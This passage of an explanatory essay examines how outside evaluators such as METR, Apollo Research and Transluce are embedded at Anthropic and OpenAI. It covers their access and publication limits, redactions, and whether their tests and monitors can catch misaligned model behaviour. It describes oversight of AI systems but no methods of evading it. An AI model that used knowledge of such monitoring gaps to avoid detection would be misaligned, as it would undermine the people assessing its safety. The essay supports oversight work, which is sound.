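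The same tests can still provide evidence about whether the released model is misaligned. Suppose aligned models pass 90% of the time and misaligned ones 40%. If the chance of misalignment was 20% before the test, a pass lowers it to 10%. A company should therefore state which claim each test supports and what result would have counted against that claim. Apollo stands to gain from the deeper access it recommends, but its argument depends on the timing of the attack, which nobody disputes.

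### Outsiders on the inside

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within the company and are meant to see what final testing misses. OpenAI has written that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation". In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control".

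As late as 5 October, while negotiating the independent reviews they had promised, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Both companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals.

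Anthropic then gave six METR employees office space, company computers and much the same access as its own risk assessors, Reuters reported on 15 October in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced its arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Company | What it can examine | Limits on what it can publish |
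|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Most of what risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training records and evidence from internal use | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
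| Transluce | OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can redact, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. This could test OpenAI's judgment directly, because METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. The fourth group at OpenAI, Goodfire, will mainly help the company's researchers, so it is closer to a contractor.

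Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation with them. That could silence the employees whose doubts never reached an executive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

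Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the limits on its work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. These disclosures don't replace missing evidence, but they show readers which questions the assessment could not answer, which helps them avoid probative blindness.

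METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report give an early idea of what outsiders can add, although METR began them before it had employee-level access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

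METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI's contribution to research, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. But it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private report gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Outsiders reading the same files were therefore less sure than Anthropic sounded in public, but not much less sure than it was in private. If Brinsa's account is right, staff had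 judged the uncertainty fairly well, but the company left much of it out of its public statement. This differs from sincere overconfidence, and outsiders could find it only because they saw both versions.

In a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers depending on METR's independence.

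A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that auditors can report more accurately when they are independent of the companies they audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied private auditors who measured factories' pollution. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

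Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators. METR takes no payment for its work, though companies give it free use of their models. Transluce is also unpaid. Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

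The assessments may also change little if decision makers can disregard them, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns. Transluce will give its complete findings, including any left out of the public version, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee can then compare an outsider's judgment with the staff's before deciding how far to trust OpenAI's alignment tests.
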